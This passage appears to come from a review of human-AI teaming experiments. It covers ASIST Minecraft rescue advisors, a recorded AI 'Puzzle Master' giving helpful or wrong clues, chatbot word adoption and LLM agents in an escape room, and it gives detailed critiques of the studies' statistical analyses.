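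A version of the same game could test the effect of predictability. One AI would always fetch the ingredient it could reach fastest. Another would stay on the left side of the table even when that was slower, so a human partner could learn its habits within a round or two. If teams with the slower AI collected more ingredients, predictability would have helped them more than speed.

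## AI advisors for search-and-rescue teams in Minecraft

The agents in the last few experiments flew drones, steered a spacecraft or fetched ingredients. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, funded a program to build agents that could only watch people work and send them messages. *Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams* (Elliott and Sandberg, 2021) describes the program's aim as building AI that infers its human partners' goals and beliefs, predicts what they will need and offers help that fits the situation.

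The third study in the ASIST program is the most useful for judging AI advisors because it tested working software, not people posing as software. It also included some teams with a human advisor and some with no advisor. The agents were not full teammates by O'Neill's criteria, because the teams could do the job without them.

### Three rescuers in a collapsed building

*Individual and team profiling to support theory of mind* (Bendell, Williams and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which 113 three-person teams searched a collapsed building in Minecraft. Teammates joined from their own computers and talked over a voice call. The medic could identify and treat injuries. The engineer could clear rubble and was the only one who knew which rooms were likely to collapse and trap someone. The transporter moved fastest and could tell from the doorway whether a room held a victim. Players could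 also put down marker blocks, which showed up on a shared map.

According to *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (Asiala, McCarthy and Huang, 2023), a victim with minor or moderate injuries was worth 10 points and a critical victim was worth 50. Critical victims took more coordination because the medic could stabilize them only with a teammate close by. Someone then had to carry the victim to the right safe zone for that injury. A transporter who found a critical victim and didn't mention it could make the team miss out on 50 points, as many as it would earn for rescuing five victims with lesser injuries.

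Each team played two 17-minute missions. New rubble fell during the first, and the shared map stopped working for a while in the second. Fifteen teams had no advisor, 14 had a human advisor, and 84 had one of six AI advisors, which separate research groups had built.

The AI advisors could follow every action and see what each player saw. They also had the players' survey answers on things like gaming experience and sense of direction, but they did not have the locations of undiscovered victims. They could help only by sending text to one, two or all three players.

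### Guessing what a teammate knows

Psychologists call people's ability to infer what others believe, want and are about to do *theory of mind*. In *The Role of Artificial Theory of Mind in Supporting Human-Agent Teaming Interactions*, Williams, Bendell and colleagues (2023) call a machine's version of it *artificial theory of mind*. For example, if the engineer walks past a critical victim while the medic is at the other end of the building, an advisor that tracks what each player has seen can infer that the medic doesn't know about the victim and suggest that the engineer tell the medic. Other advice, such as a reminder that three minutes are left, requires only a clock and no inference about what players know.

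The six designs had little in common. Some advisors estimated what each player knew about the building. *Effectiveness of Teamwork-Level Interventions* (Pynadath, Gurney and colleagues, 2023) describes the University of Southern California's advisor, which relied on other programs' scores for qualities such as effort, trust and leadership and did not model the building or the task. It used these scores to estimate the team's coordination and motivation, then chose whichever of seven kinds of message it predicted would improve those qualities most. One kind pointed out that a player had ignored a teammate's requests. The developers set the strength of the links in the advisor's model by hand, with what they call "significant guesswork."

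The study may not have tested theory of mind much. *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that people and advisors could do the ASIST tasks without it, and perhaps did best that way. The program also tested the ability more directly in *Establishing Human Observer Criterion in Evaluating Artificial Social Intelligence Agents*, where agents had to infer what training players had received and predict which type of victim they would rescue next. However, an agent could answer all of these questions correctly and still be unable to work out what to say to the player.

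### What the advisors said

For *Interventions by Artificial Socially Intelligent Agents in Collaborative Environments*, Bendell, Williams and colleagues (2023) read 2,067 messages from 232 missions and sorted them into 14 types. The number of missions is puzzling, because at two missions per team, the 84 teams with an AI advisor would have played only 168, and all 113 teams only 226.

In *Artificial Social Intelligence in Action*, Williams, Bendell and colleagues (2023) then compared each team's mix of messages with its score. They used only the second mission so that learning the game between missions would not affect the results. The table shows four of the message types, including the theory-of-mind messages from the separate paper by Williams and colleagues. A correlation (r) runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship.

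| Type of message | Example | Share of all messages | Correlation of a mission's share with its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | "there are currently 5 stabilized victims that need transport" | 3.2% | 0.32 |
| Status update | "There are 3 minutes left." | 6.5% | 0.25 |
| Explicit theory of mind | "Blue, it seems you need some help to rescue a critical victim." | 14.5% | −0.08 (not significant) |
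| Motivation | "Keep going! Do your best teamwork." | 30.2% | −0.24 |

These correlations are modest, with 0.32 accounting for about 10 percent of the variation in scores and −0.24 for about 6 percent.

If the proportions apply to all 2,067 messages, the advisors sent about 620 motivational messages but only about 67 that shared information. In that case, most missions had no information-sharing message, and the strongest correlation in the table depends on the few that had one.

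The motivational messages were very unevenly spread across missions. In one 15-minute mission, an advisor sent "Keep going! Do your best teamwork." 38 times and "Great job adapting your behavior!" 11 times. That mission accounts for about 8 percent of all the motivational messages in the study. Williams and colleagues suggest that the cheering was distracting or irrelevant, which is plausible, but the correlations can't confirm it.

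### A larger share of what?

One problem is that the researchers correlated scores with each message type's share of all messages. Because the shares must add up to 100 percent, sending more of one type automatically lowers the share of the others. In the three invented missions below, the advisor gives exactly the same amount of information.

| Mission | Information | Motivation | Other | Information share | Motivation share | Score |
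|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 8 | 20% | 0% | 600 |
| B | 2 | 10 | 8 | 10% | 50% | 550 |
| C | 2 | 30 | 8 | 5% | 75% | 500 |

Suppose cheering distracts these teams and lowers their scores. Information would then make up a larger share of the messages in higher-scoring teams, so it would look helpful even though every team got the same two informational messages.

The opposite mistake is just as easy. Suppose every team gets four motivational messages, which have no effect, and five messages of other kinds. One team also gets one useful piece of information, and another gets 11. The second team scores higher, and motivational messages make up 20 percent of its total instead of 40 percent, so they look harmful. Both scenarios produce the pattern in the real data, where scores correlate positively with information and negatively with motivation.

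In the real study, the first mistake is the bigger worry. Motivation made up almost a third of the messages, so adding more of it would shrink the information share a lot, while a few extra pieces of information would hardly change the motivation share. For teams with one of the six advisors, built by the company Charles River Analytics, Bendell and colleagues found that information correlated with score at 0.54 and motivation at −0.56. These correlations are so close to symmetrical that they could easily be one finding counted twice.

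Using counts instead of shares would avoid this problem but create another, because the number of motivational messages a team received was strongly correlated with its total number of messages (r = 0.91). Some correlation is unavoidable, since motivational messages are part of the total, but it means that any harm could come from the encouragement itself or from frequent interruptions. The total number of messages had no significant relationship with score, which is some evidence against interruptions alone being the cause.

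The result for theory of mind also depended on whether messages were measured by count or by share. Teams that received more messages like "it seems you need some help" scored lower (r = −0.29), but the share of such messages was not clearly related to score.

### Advice goes to teams that need it

The advisors also reacted to what teams did, so a team's performance could affect its messages as well as the reverse. An advisor can only announce that five stabilized victims need transport if the team has already stabilized five victims. Good teams would get more of these messages even if nobody read them. But an advisor is likely to tell a player stuck beside a critical victim that they seem to need help. That alone could explain why theory-of-mind messages were associated with low scores.

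Missions in which the Southern California advisor pointed out that someone was ignoring requests had an average of 46 unanswered requests, compared with 26 in missions in which it did not.

Among teams with this advisor, those with a larger share of reminders about marker blocks placed fewer of them (r = −0.60). Because the advisor reacts to what teams do, it probably gave these reminders to teams that weren't using markers. Bendell and colleagues instead write that the reminders led to less use of markers.

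Pynadath and colleagues tried to get around this by comparing the same team before and after a message from the advisor. Ignored requests became less frequent in 12 of the 18 missions in which the advisor pointed them out. This is encouraging, but when an advisor steps in because things are unusually bad, they will often improve anyway. In a related message, the advisor asked the team to help a player who had at least five unanswered requests. The problem eased in only two of 20 missions after that message, so either things don't always improve by themselves or the message made them worse.

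The number of tests is another reason for caution. Bendell and colleagues call their analysis exploratory and warn that it may contain false positives. Correlating all 14 message types with mission score for each of six advisors would take 84 tests, and about four would be significant by chance. The paper reports four significant correlations with mission score, each based on about 14 teams.

The pooled results are slightly more reliable, although the researchers used one-tailed tests, which look for an effect in one direction and halve the p-value. In the theory-of-mind paper, they tested the same correlation for a positive effect (p = .997) and then for a negative one (p = .003), which defeats the purpose of choosing a direction. The p-values for information, status updates and motivation would all still be below .05 if doubled. The correlations are probably real, but their cause is unknown.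 To find it, researchers would have to assign the content of messages at random, as they did in a later experiment with a voice assistant.

### Did teams do better with an advisor?

Bendell and colleagues (2024) compared teams with an AI advisor, a human advisor or no advisor. They first sorted people by *taskwork potential* and *teamwork potential*. They measured taskwork potential with a sense-of-direction survey, gaming experience and a short skills test in Minecraft. They measured teamwork potential with a test of reading emotions in photographs of eyes and surveys about social confidence and attitudes to group work. A person counted as high on either if they scored above the median on at least two of its three measures. Each team took the label that most of its members had.

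The comparison used only teams that were high on both kinds of potential or low on both. Overall, the type of advisor made no significant difference to the score (p = .382), but its effect depended on the team's potential (p = .019). Low-potential teams did better with an advisor than without one, and the benefit was about the same whether the advisor was an AI or a human. High-potential teams did best with a human advisor and may have done slightly worse with an AI than with no advisor.

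The evidence that beginners gain more from reminders is thin, though the idea makes sense. The analysis included about 54 teams in six groups. If strong and weak teams were equally common in every condition, each of the four groups without an AI advisor had only three or four teams. One or two unusually bad teams without an advisor could make the AI look very helpful to weak teams.

Advisors had a clearer effect on how much time teams lost to players getting trapped in collapsing rooms. Teams without an advisor lost more (p = .005). A well-timed reminder could prevent this kind of mistake, since the engineer knew where the dangerous rooms were and only had to tell the others.

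Pynadath and colleagues report that, across the whole study, even teams with a human advisor did not perform significantly better than teams with none. Teams with the researchers' own AI advisor had the lowest scores, though they ranked highest on a measure of collective effort. That advisor sent the fewest messages, and its teams had generally done worse on tests of game skill before the missions, so the low scores may be weak evidence about the quality of its advice.

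### Talking differently with an AI around

In *TRIBE*, Jalal-Kamali, Gurney and colleagues (2026) studied how the advisors affected what teammates said to one another. They used software to sort 222 missions into eight clusters by the topics in their transcripts. The average score was 635 in the best cluster and 421 in the worst. They then divided each mission into ten parts and tracked how teams moved between clusters as their conversation changed.

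These movements differed significantly from those of teams without an advisor for each of the six AI advisors, but not for the human advisor (p = .31). The AI advisors may therefore have disturbed the conversation more than a person would. However, the tests apparently treated every movement as independent, although each team contributed many, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. The differences also don't show that the conversations were worse.

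Teams without an advisor spent the most time in the good clusters. Jalal-Kamali and colleagues conclude that this group simply got stronger teams, since 16 of its 28 missions belonged to the top three clusters and only five to the bottom three. These counts don't support that conclusion, because the clusters reflect what people said during the missions, when the advisors were already sending messages. Unhelpful advice could have produced the same imbalance. Only measures from before the missions, such as the game-skill tests, can show that some advisors got weaker teams.

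### A fourth study, with bombs

*Artificial social intelligence in teamwork* (2025) describes the task in ASIST's fourth study, which switched from rescuing victims to disposing of bombs. A bomb might need a red tool, then a green one, then a blue one, but no player could carry more than two colors, so teammates had to plan who would bring which tools. They had ten minutes in the field, and the clock stopped whenever they went back to a shop to plan and buy tools. The study used two AI advisors, ATLAS and RITA, whose messages appeared in pop-up boxes with a few ready-made replies.

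The study was much larger than the third, with 1,095 completed missions, but it found no clear performance benefit from the advisors over what human-only teams might be expected to achieve. Strong teams seemed to gain most, especially from suggestions about dividing the work, whereas in the third study weak teams gained. The two studies used different tasks and advisors, so their results don't strictly contradict each other, but neither is a good basis for deciding which teams should get an advisor.

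The advisors' pop-ups could arrive while a player was busy with a bomb. The advisors also had no memory of players from earlier missions, so veterans got the same simple advice as beginners. In Arizona State University's *Teaching AI about social intelligence through Minecraft*, Adam Fouse, an engineer at Aptima who worked on the program, calls the AI's ability to supply the right information at the right time "a bit limited." Other researchers have worked on the timing, for example with an AI coach that gives advice when it detects that teammates' plans diverge.

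### Who liked the advisors?

The 2025 paper is mainly about how a team's traits shaped its opinions. Teams high in both taskwork and teamwork potential rated their AI advisor the most trustworthy and helpful, and teams low in both rated theirs lowest. Teams that scored well thought better of themselves, but no better of their advisor. People may have given the advisor neither credit nor blame because they didn't see it as part of the team.

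These effects were small, and the analysis probably overstates how certain they are. Only 276 people played the 1,095 missions, and one of them played 131. The researchers analyzed each mission as though it came from a separate team, so the opinions of the people who played most were counted many times. Most of the players were also young men, with an average age of 20.

Opinions followed a different pattern in the third study, where people with high teamwork potential but low taskwork potential found their AI advisor most reasonable. They may have welcomed advice because they were willing to cooperate and not very good at the game. People low in both gave the lowest ratings. Teams made up mostly of such people nevertheless seemed to gain the most from having an AI advisor, so a designer who relied on these ratings might have removed the advisor from the teams it was helping.

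## A voice assistant that speaks at fixed minutes

The Minecraft advisors reacted to what teams did, so a struggling team could trigger certain messages. Recorded messages on a fixed schedule avoid this problem. In *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*, Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2026) played clues to 20 teams at set times and randomly assigned each team either helpful or wrong clues. They wanted to know how an assistant that nobody can talk to changes the way people talk to each other. *Collective Attention in Human-AI Teams* (Zvelebilova, Savage and Riedl, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, gives more detail on some of the results.

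*Collective attention* means that a group's members are attending to the same thing at the same time. The researchers measured it by what teams talked about.

### The Cursed Treasure Puzzle

The 69 participants, mostly young adults, worked in teams of three or four over a video call. Each team had 40 minutes to study pictures of treasure chests and work out the rule behind each of several curses. A chest had the octopus curse, for example, if none of its gems touched. Each curse had a symbol that people could describe in different ways, so one team might call a pair of crossed swords "duel" and another "swords." Members had to agree on a name for a symbol before they could easily direct each other to it.

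The assistant, called the AI Puzzle Master, appeared on the call as a black screen with its name on it. It played one recorded clue about each curse, roughly every five to seven minutes, and teams couldn't ask it for anything. In one example, the helpful clue linked the octopus rule to the separation between the gems, while the wrong version linked it to their sizes. Half the teams heard a voice actor and half heard a text-to-speech program. Combined with the two versions of the clues, this made four conditions with five teams in each. An experimenter told every team that the Puzzle Master was an AI that could offer helpful information, and nobody warned them that it might be wrong.

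The Puzzle Master is not a teammate by O'Neill's criteria because it is a recording and cannot act on its own. The researchers accept this limitation so that they can control the content and timing of its messages.

Some clues came at better moments than others. Team 18 heard wrong clues in the human voice. The first came at 15:07 and concerned a curse the team had not yet discussed. The second came five minutes later and contradicted a pattern the team had begun to see. Team 19 heard helpful clues in the robotic voice, and the first two fitted what members had already noticed.

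### Scoring the move from "diamond" to "gem"

The researchers transcribed the conversations and marked every mention of a curse, a gem or a symbol. For each object, they calculated a word-adoption score, which is the number of mentions that used the assistant's word divided by all mentions so far.

Team 18 referred to the gems seven times before the first clue and called them "diamonds" every time, so its score was 0/7. The clue included the word "gems." The team then referred to the gems eight times before the second clue and said "gem" every time, which raised its score to 8/15, or 53 percent.

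The team had switched completely, but its score was only a little over half because the old mentions still counted. If it had said "diamond" only twice before the clue, the same eight mentions of "gem" would have given it a score of 80 percent. A team that said "gem" from the beginning would stay at 100 percent and seem unaffected by the clue. The score therefore depends on what a team said before the clue as well as on how it reacted to the assistant.

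Team members also tend to settle on shared words without any help. A rise in the score after a clue could be part of that process, so the researchers compared words in the clue with words it left out. Here is an invented example for a clue about the "eye patch" curse.

| Assistant's word | Score before the clue | Score after the clue | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Eye patch" (in the clue) | 20% | 45% | +25 points |
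| "Octopus" (not in the clue) | 60% | 65% | +5 points |

The team moved toward the assistant's word for both curses, but the clue can't have directly caused the five-point rise for "octopus." Subtracting those five points from the 25-point rise for "eye patch" leaves an estimated effect of 20 points. Economists call this method *difference-in-differences*. The actual analysis pooled all the clues and teams, and adjusted for elapsed time and how often a team mentioned each object.

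The method assumes that both words would have gained equally without the clue, which may not be true here. A word that nearly everyone already uses can't gain much, which would make the clue look more powerful than it was. An earlier clue might also have continued to make "octopus" more popular, which would make the later clue look weaker. Still, this method supports claims about cause much better than the correlations in the Minecraft study do.

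### Right or wrong, a clue changes the subject

Teams were 1.5 times as likely to discuss something just after the assistant named it as they were at other times. The effect did not differ significantly between helpful and wrong clues or between the two voices.

This is the experiment's most convincing result, though it isn't surprising that people stuck on a puzzle discuss a hint about it. More importantly, a wrong clue seems to take up about as much of the conversation as a right one. After the first clue, Team 18 dropped what it was doing to look for a pattern that wasn't there. Even a team that rejects a bad suggestion has to spend some time on it first.

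### Which words teams adopted

Riedl and colleagues divide the assistant's words into core terms (the names of the curses) and peripheral terms (the words for gems and symbols). They conclude that teams adopted core terms from a helpful assistant and peripheral terms from an unhelpful one.

The next table shows results by condition. Its first column of figures gives the estimated change in the score for core terms after a clue. A survey measured agreement between mental models, and the pronoun counts are averages per team.

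| Voice and clues | Core terms | Agreement between mental models | Pronouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, helpful | +15 points | Medium | 281 |
| Human, wrong | +11 points | Lowest | 223 |
| Robotic, helpful | +6 points | Medium | 269 |
| Robotic, wrong | −1 point | Highest | 297 |

The results for core terms fit the conclusion poorly. Teams with the human voice adopted almost as many core terms when the clues were wrong as when they were helpful, and the four-point difference was not significant. The difference between helpful and wrong clues was not significant across both voices either. The difference between voices was significant, with adoption at about 14 points for the human voice and only three for the robotic one. The assistant's voice therefore seems to have mattered more than whether its clues were right.

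Trust doesn't explain this. Participants rated the assistant that gave wrong clues as much less trustworthy and less intelligent, but the voice made no significant difference to trust (p = .570). A team has little reason to change a word that already works. Team 19 trusted its assistant but kept saying "heartbreak" for the curse that the assistant called "quadruple bypass." One member even pointed out that the two names meant the same thing.

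Peripheral terms followed a different pattern. Teams moved about 11 points toward the assistant's words after wrong clues and 16 points away from them after helpful clues. The researchers suggest that teams with a misleading assistant were so busy judging its claims about the curses that they didn't notice themselves picking up its other words. This explanation might fit Team 18, which adopted "gem" just before it grew suspicious, but it doesn't explain why a helpful assistant would make people less likely to say "gem."

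The peripheral result also depends on a single word, "gem," because the assistant never said "symbols" and teams could have picked up no other peripheral word from it. Teams that already said "gem" could not shift toward it. The ten teams with wrong clues would therefore seem more open to the assistant's influence if, by chance, more of them started out saying "diamond." An experiment with a dozen neutral objects, each with a made-up name, would be less affected by such chance differences.

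### Influence without membership

Among participants, 77 percent disagreed that the assistant was a member of the team, and 93 percent disagreed that it was a leader. People can evidently pick up a topic or a word from something they don't consider part of their team.

Researchers who survey people about AI teammates often measure whether they accept an agent or feel that they share an understanding with it. These surveys could miss an assistant's influence on what a team discusses, because a team could rate it poorly on all of these measures and still spend several minutes on whatever it mentioned last.

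The name "Puzzle Master" may have given the assistant some authority anyway, as Riedl and colleagues acknowledge. It suggests someone who knows the answers. When a member of Team 18 suggested that the clues were meant to mislead them, another replied, "we have to trust the Puzzle Master." The same recording might have had less effect on the conversation under a less authoritative name.

It is also unclear whether it mattered that the assistant was artificial, since every team was told it was an AI. Earlier studies of one person talking to one machine conflict on whether people copy a machine's words more or less than another person's. Riedl and colleagues say that a static instruction sheet would probably have a similar effect. They think AI is more worrying because people can check an instruction sheet in advance, but nobody can check everything a chatbot will say. That is a fair concern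 about how many unreviewed words AI produces, but the experiment used only a handful of recordings that the researchers had written themselves.

### Did a bad robot bring people together?

Surprisingly, the worst assistant, which had a robotic voice and gave wrong clues, seemed to be good for teams. Teams that used it had the most similar mental models and used the most pronouns, which the researchers treat as a sign of cohesion. Teams whose assistant gave wrong clues in a human voice came last on both measures.

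The proposed explanation draws on *social identity theory*, which holds that people define their group partly by contrast with outsiders. Teammates can easily reject an assistant that sounds like a robot and talks nonsense, and rejecting it together makes them feel more like a group. A misleading assistant with a human voice is harder to reject, so its clues cause doubt and confusion within the team.

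The mental-model result gives this idea little support. After the puzzle, participants rated statements such as "my team knows specific strategies for completing various tasks." The researchers then calculated the standard deviation, a measure of spread, of the answers within each team. If three members all answer 4, the standard deviation is zero, which counts as perfect alignment. If they answer 2, 4 and 5, it is about 1.5.

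This shows whether members have similar opinions of their team, which is different from understanding the task in the same way. Three people could get a perfect score by all strongly agreeing that the team knows its strategies, even if each has a different strategy in mind. They could also get one by all answering 1, agreeing that the team has no idea what it is doing. Pathfinder's similarity scores come closer to measuring a shared mental model.

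A more basic problem is that the statistical test apparently treated the participants as independent. Agreement is a property of a team, so the experiment produced only 20 measurements, five in each condition. But the reported result, F(3, 65) = 5.5, implies 69 separate measurements, because the second number in brackets is the number of measurements minus the number of groups, which is four here.

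The reported p-value of .041 doesn't fit either, because an F of 5.5 with those degrees of freedom gives a p-value of about .002. If the researchers assigned each team's score to all its members, which would explain the 65, then counting each team once would reduce F to roughly 1.4 and raise the p-value to about .3. In that case, the differences between conditions could easily be due to chance. The published numbers aren't enough to determine what happened, so the mental-model result provides almost no evidence until someone reanalyzes the data by team.

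The pronoun result is also weak. The researchers counted first- and third-person pronouns, reasoning that people use them more when they trust others to know what they mean. "We" was the most common pronoun in teams with a helpful human voice, but teams with a misleading human voice rarely used it. The counts are raw, so a team that talked more would seem more united. Third-person pronouns also include "it" and "they," which might refer to the gems or the assistant.

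In 2024, Zvelebilova and colleagues described these differences without testing them, writing that they had too few teams for valid statistical tests. The 2026 version has the same 20 teams but lists a causal effect of AI on social cohesion among its findings. Pronoun use and agreement between mental models tended to go together across teams, but that link was not significant (p = .115).

The survey offers slightly better evidence that people saw the misleading robot as an outsider, since 93 percent of participants in that condition said it wasn't part of the team. But 77 percent of all participants said this about their assistant, so about 72 percent in the other three conditions must have said it too. Most people didn't consider the assistant part of the team whatever it sounded like, so it isn't clear that a human voice made it hard to see the assistant as an outsider.

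A robot had mixed effects on these group boundaries in *The Influence of Robot Verbal Support on Human Team Members*, where each group had two human insiders, one human outsider and a robot. The outsider talked more when the robot gave them verbal support, but the insiders gave the outsider fewer signals that they were listening, such as "yeah" or "mm-hm." The insiders may have left the encouragement to the robot. An agent that helps one person join in can therefore lead the others to do less to include that person.

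### No silent teams and no other schedule

Every team in the puzzle experiment had an assistant, so there was no unassisted group for comparison. Comparing words within each team can still show whether a clue changed the conversation. The mental-model and pronoun results don't allow this comparison, because each team has only one score for the whole session. Riedl and colleagues write that the misleading human voice disrupted the natural alignment of mental models and that the misleading robot improved it, but they would have needed some teams without an assistant to know what alignment is natural.

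All the teams also heard the clues in the same order and at about the same minutes, so the experiment can't show whether minute 15 was a better time for the first clue than minute 5. The first clue was always about the same curse, so the effect of hearing a clue early can't be separated from the effect of its subject. The experiment does show that an interjection redirects attention when it comes.

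An earlier robot experiment did include silent groups. In *Vulnerable robots positively shape human conversational dynamics in a human–robot team* (Traeger, Strohkorb Sebo and colleagues, 2020), 51 groups of three people built railroad routes on tablets with a small humanoid robot. Each group played 30 rounds, and if any player failed a round, the whole group failed it. In some groups, the robot ended each round with a vulnerable comment, such as a joke or personal story. In others, it made a neutral comment about the task or said nothing. The schedule was the same in all the groups, so only the robot's speech differed.

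People in groups with the vulnerable robot talked for an average of 254 seconds over the game, compared with 124 seconds with the neutral robot and 120 with the silent one. Most of this talk was between the humans. The neutral robot spoke as often as the vulnerable one but had no clear effect on how much people talked.

Members shared the talking time more evenly with either speaking robot, even the neutral one, than with the silent robot. A machine that speaks at regular intervals may therefore give quieter people a chance to talk, even if its comments are dull. But Traeger and colleagues found that whether people talked more depended on what the robot said.

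This fits badly with the claim by Riedl and colleagues that mere exposure to AI drives its influence. Their own puzzle results also fit badly with it, because teams with the robotic voice and wrong clues had as much exposure as the others but did not move toward the assistant's core terms at all.

### Words that outlast the chatbot

The 2026 paper's other experiment tested whether people carry a chatbot's language into a later conversation with a human. Participants drafted replies to customer complaints using one of two randomly assigned versions of ChatGPT, one with a formal, corporate style and the other with a warm style. The two versions used quite different words. The count for "regarding" was 32 in the formal condition and 3 in the warm one, while the count for "sorry" was 3 in the formal condition and 35 in the warm one.

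Each participant then discussed the task in a face-to-face interview, with no AI present. For every remark, the researchers counted the words that the participant's own chatbot had introduced, and compared that count with the count for words from an exposure the participant hadn't had. They shuffled the real and alternative exposures 2,000 times to see how large a difference chance would produce. They conclude that participants reused their chatbot's language more than the shared task would explain.

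Random assignment makes this good evidence that the chatbot affected what people said, but it is less clear that the chatbot changed how they speak. Someone who has just written an apologetic email will probably say "sorry" when describing it. The researchers repeated the analysis without remarks that referred to an AI, but that would not exclude remarks about the email that didn't mention the AI.

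Participants in the same experiment also described in writing how a customer service team should handle complaints, both before and after using the chatbot. Afterward, the answers of people who had used the same version were not significantly more alike than chance would predict (p = .442). The answers were short, so this test could have missed an effect.

The researchers then tested, in 40 slightly different ways, whether the two versions had moved people's answers in different directions. The smallest p-value was .043. Combining the results with one method gave p = .142. Another method gave a tiny p-value, but it assumes that the tests are independent, and all 40 used the same answers. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that people repeat a chatbot's words, but little evidence that they adopt its ideas about teamwork.

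Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, ran a more controlled test of whether people keep using an AI's words after they stop talking to it. In their experiment, 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The researchers had secretly set it to favor one of two synonyms, chosen at random, such as "mug" over "cup." Participants then spent three minutes on unrelated tasks and described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58 percent of the time and the alternative 23 percent of the time. Only 15 people had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

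Either "mug" or "cup" would do, so the content of the task can't explain the preference. But the participants were speaking to an imagined future player, so nobody could lead them back to "cup" by using it in reply. In a real team, a chatbot's word competes with those of several other people.

Sharing words is often useful. *Speech Entrainment in Multi-Party Conversations with a Digital Agent* (2026) describes earlier research in which teams playing a cooperative board game came to speak more alike, and the teams that converged more were more effective. It makes little difference whether a puzzle team settles on "gem" or "diamond," as long as everyone knows what it means. But some words also suggest how to think about what they name. Zvelebilova and colleagues point out that "quadruple bypass" draws attention to medicine and numbers, while "heartbreak" suggests emotion. A team that adopts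 an assistant's name for a problem may also adopt a view of what kind of problem it is.

People don't necessarily keep using these words. Yakura and colleagues also analyzed unscripted speech in podcasts, and estimated that use of "delve," a word early ChatGPT used often, rose to about 44 percent above its expected level in science and technology shows, then fell to about 15 percent below it. Newer models had started using the word less, but it had also become widely known as a sign of AI writing, and some speakers were probably avoiding it.

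## Language-model agents that speak unasked in an escape room

Mukhopadhyay, Salubre and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring The Impact Of Proactive Generative AI Agent Roles*, tested two agents that, unlike the Puzzle Master, could hear the teams they advised. Software transcribed each group's conversation and passed it to a language model. Ava, the *peer*, offered ideas about how to solve a puzzle. Fiona, the *facilitator*, summarized the discussion and suggested ways to organize the work. Every group also solved a puzzle with no AI, a comparison that the Puzzle Master experiment lacked.

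Six groups of four people took part. All 24 were employees of one company, 19 men and five women, according to an earlier report on the same experiment, *Towards Understanding The Impact of Generative AI Agent Roles* (Mukhopadhyay, Luther and colleagues, 2026). The members of each group already knew one another, unlike the strangers in the first drone experiment.

### Two screens and twenty minutes

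Each puzzle was a digital escape room with three linked sub-puzzles spread over two large screens. In one sub-puzzle, a strip of green and yellow squares on the first screen showed the order in which to press green and yellow buttons on the second. Pressing them in the right order revealed a symbol the group needed for the next step. People could walk between the screens, but staying put and talking was faster. They could also split up and work on several sub-puzzles at once. A group had 20 minutes and could score up to 15 points, in steps of five.

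The researchers rotated the three conditions (no AI, Ava and Fiona) so that each came first for two groups, second for two and third for two. Each condition also appeared twice with each puzzle. This kept an easy puzzle or the groups' growing experience from favoring one agent overall.

### When the agents spoke

A timer decided when both agents spoke.

| When | Ava (peer) | Fiona (facilitator) |
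|---|---|---|
| Start | Introduced itself | Suggested exploring alone, then in pairs, then as a group |
| Every three minutes | Read out a new idea, six in all | Announced a written summary of the last three minutes, starting after the first time reminder |
| Minutes 5, 10 and 15 | – | Gave a time reminder |
| Minute 13 | – | Suggested dividing up the unsolved parts |
| On request | Answered typed questions | – |

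OpenAI's o3 needed more than a minute to produce each of Ava's ideas, so the researchers generated them in advance. Every group that had Ava for a given puzzle heard the same six ideas. A faster model added a sentence linking each idea to what the group had been discussing, but the timing of the messages did not depend on the discussion.

The researchers chose puzzles that the language models of the time could not solve, and they told participants that Ava didn't know the answers. For Puzzle 1, Ava first suggested reading green squares as ones and yellow squares as zeros, which gives the binary number 110100101, or 421. The answer was wrong, but the suggestion drew attention to the strip, which mattered. About half of Ava's ideas linked the right elements across the two screens. A current model might solve these puzzles, and groups would probably react differently to a peer that was usually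 right.

Fiona interrupted at least as often as Ava, counting the reminders and the announcements of new summaries, so the number of interruptions is unlikely to explain any difference between them. But each of Ava's ideas probably took more attention because the group had to evaluate it.

### Scores that are really ranks

Groups scored lower with Ava than with Fiona (p = .006). Scores with no AI did not differ reliably from scores with either agent (p = .070 for each comparison). Mukhopadhyay and colleagues report average scores of 14.50 with Fiona, 9.33 with no AI and 4.67 with Ava, but these are almost certainly average ranks rather than points on the 15-point scale.

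The reported averages appear to be average ranks rather than scores. The average for Puzzle 1 is 15.50, which is more than any group could score. The three figures for the agents average 9.5, as do the ranks of 18 sessions ordered from 1 (lowest) to 18 (highest). The other measures fit the same pattern. For example, participants rated coordination from 1 to 5, but the reported averages are 9 or 10.

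| Measure | Range of ranks | No AI | Ava | Fiona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle score | 1–18 | 9.33 | 4.67 | 14.50 |
| Perceived coordination | 1–18 | 9.17 | 9.17 | 10.17 |
| Workload | 1–72 | 31.6 | 47.5 | 30.4 |
| Agent's credit for improving coordination | 1–12 | – | 9.42 | 3.58 |

The ranks come from the aligned rank transform, which *An Aligned Rank Transform Procedure for Multifactor Contrast Tests* (2021) describes. The method adjusts each score for other influences, such as the difficulty of the puzzle, and then ranks the adjusted scores. In a simplified, invented example, groups average 12 points on an easy puzzle and 6 on a hard one. The adjustment subtracts 3 from each easy-puzzle score and adds 3 to each hard-puzzle score, so both puzzles average 9. A group that scored 10 on the easy puzzle then has 7, and a group that scored 10 on the hard puzzle has 13 and ranks higher.

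The average rank for six sessions can range from 3.5 to 15.5. Fiona's 14.50 and Ava's 4.67 are close to these limits, so nearly all the adjusted scores with Fiona were higher than those with Ava. Ranks don't show how much higher, so groups might have solved an average of one more sub-puzzle with Fiona than with Ava, or only a fraction of one.

The Aligned Rank Transform may also be a poor fit for these scores. With eighteen sessions and only four possible scores, many sessions must be tied. The method's adjustment can turn tied scores into slightly different ones, which are then ranked as if the differences were real. In *The illusory promise of the Aligned Rank Transform*, Tsandilas and Casiez warn that the method can produce too many false positives in various situations, including with data that have only a few possible values.

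### What six groups can show

With only six groups, a test that just counts wins would give p = .031 even if every group had scored higher with Fiona than with Ava, which is modest evidence. The reported .006 depends on the adjustment for puzzle difficulty and on the ranking method being reliable. The result is still reasonable evidence that the two agents affected groups differently, because each group served as its own comparison, but the study needs repeating with more groups.

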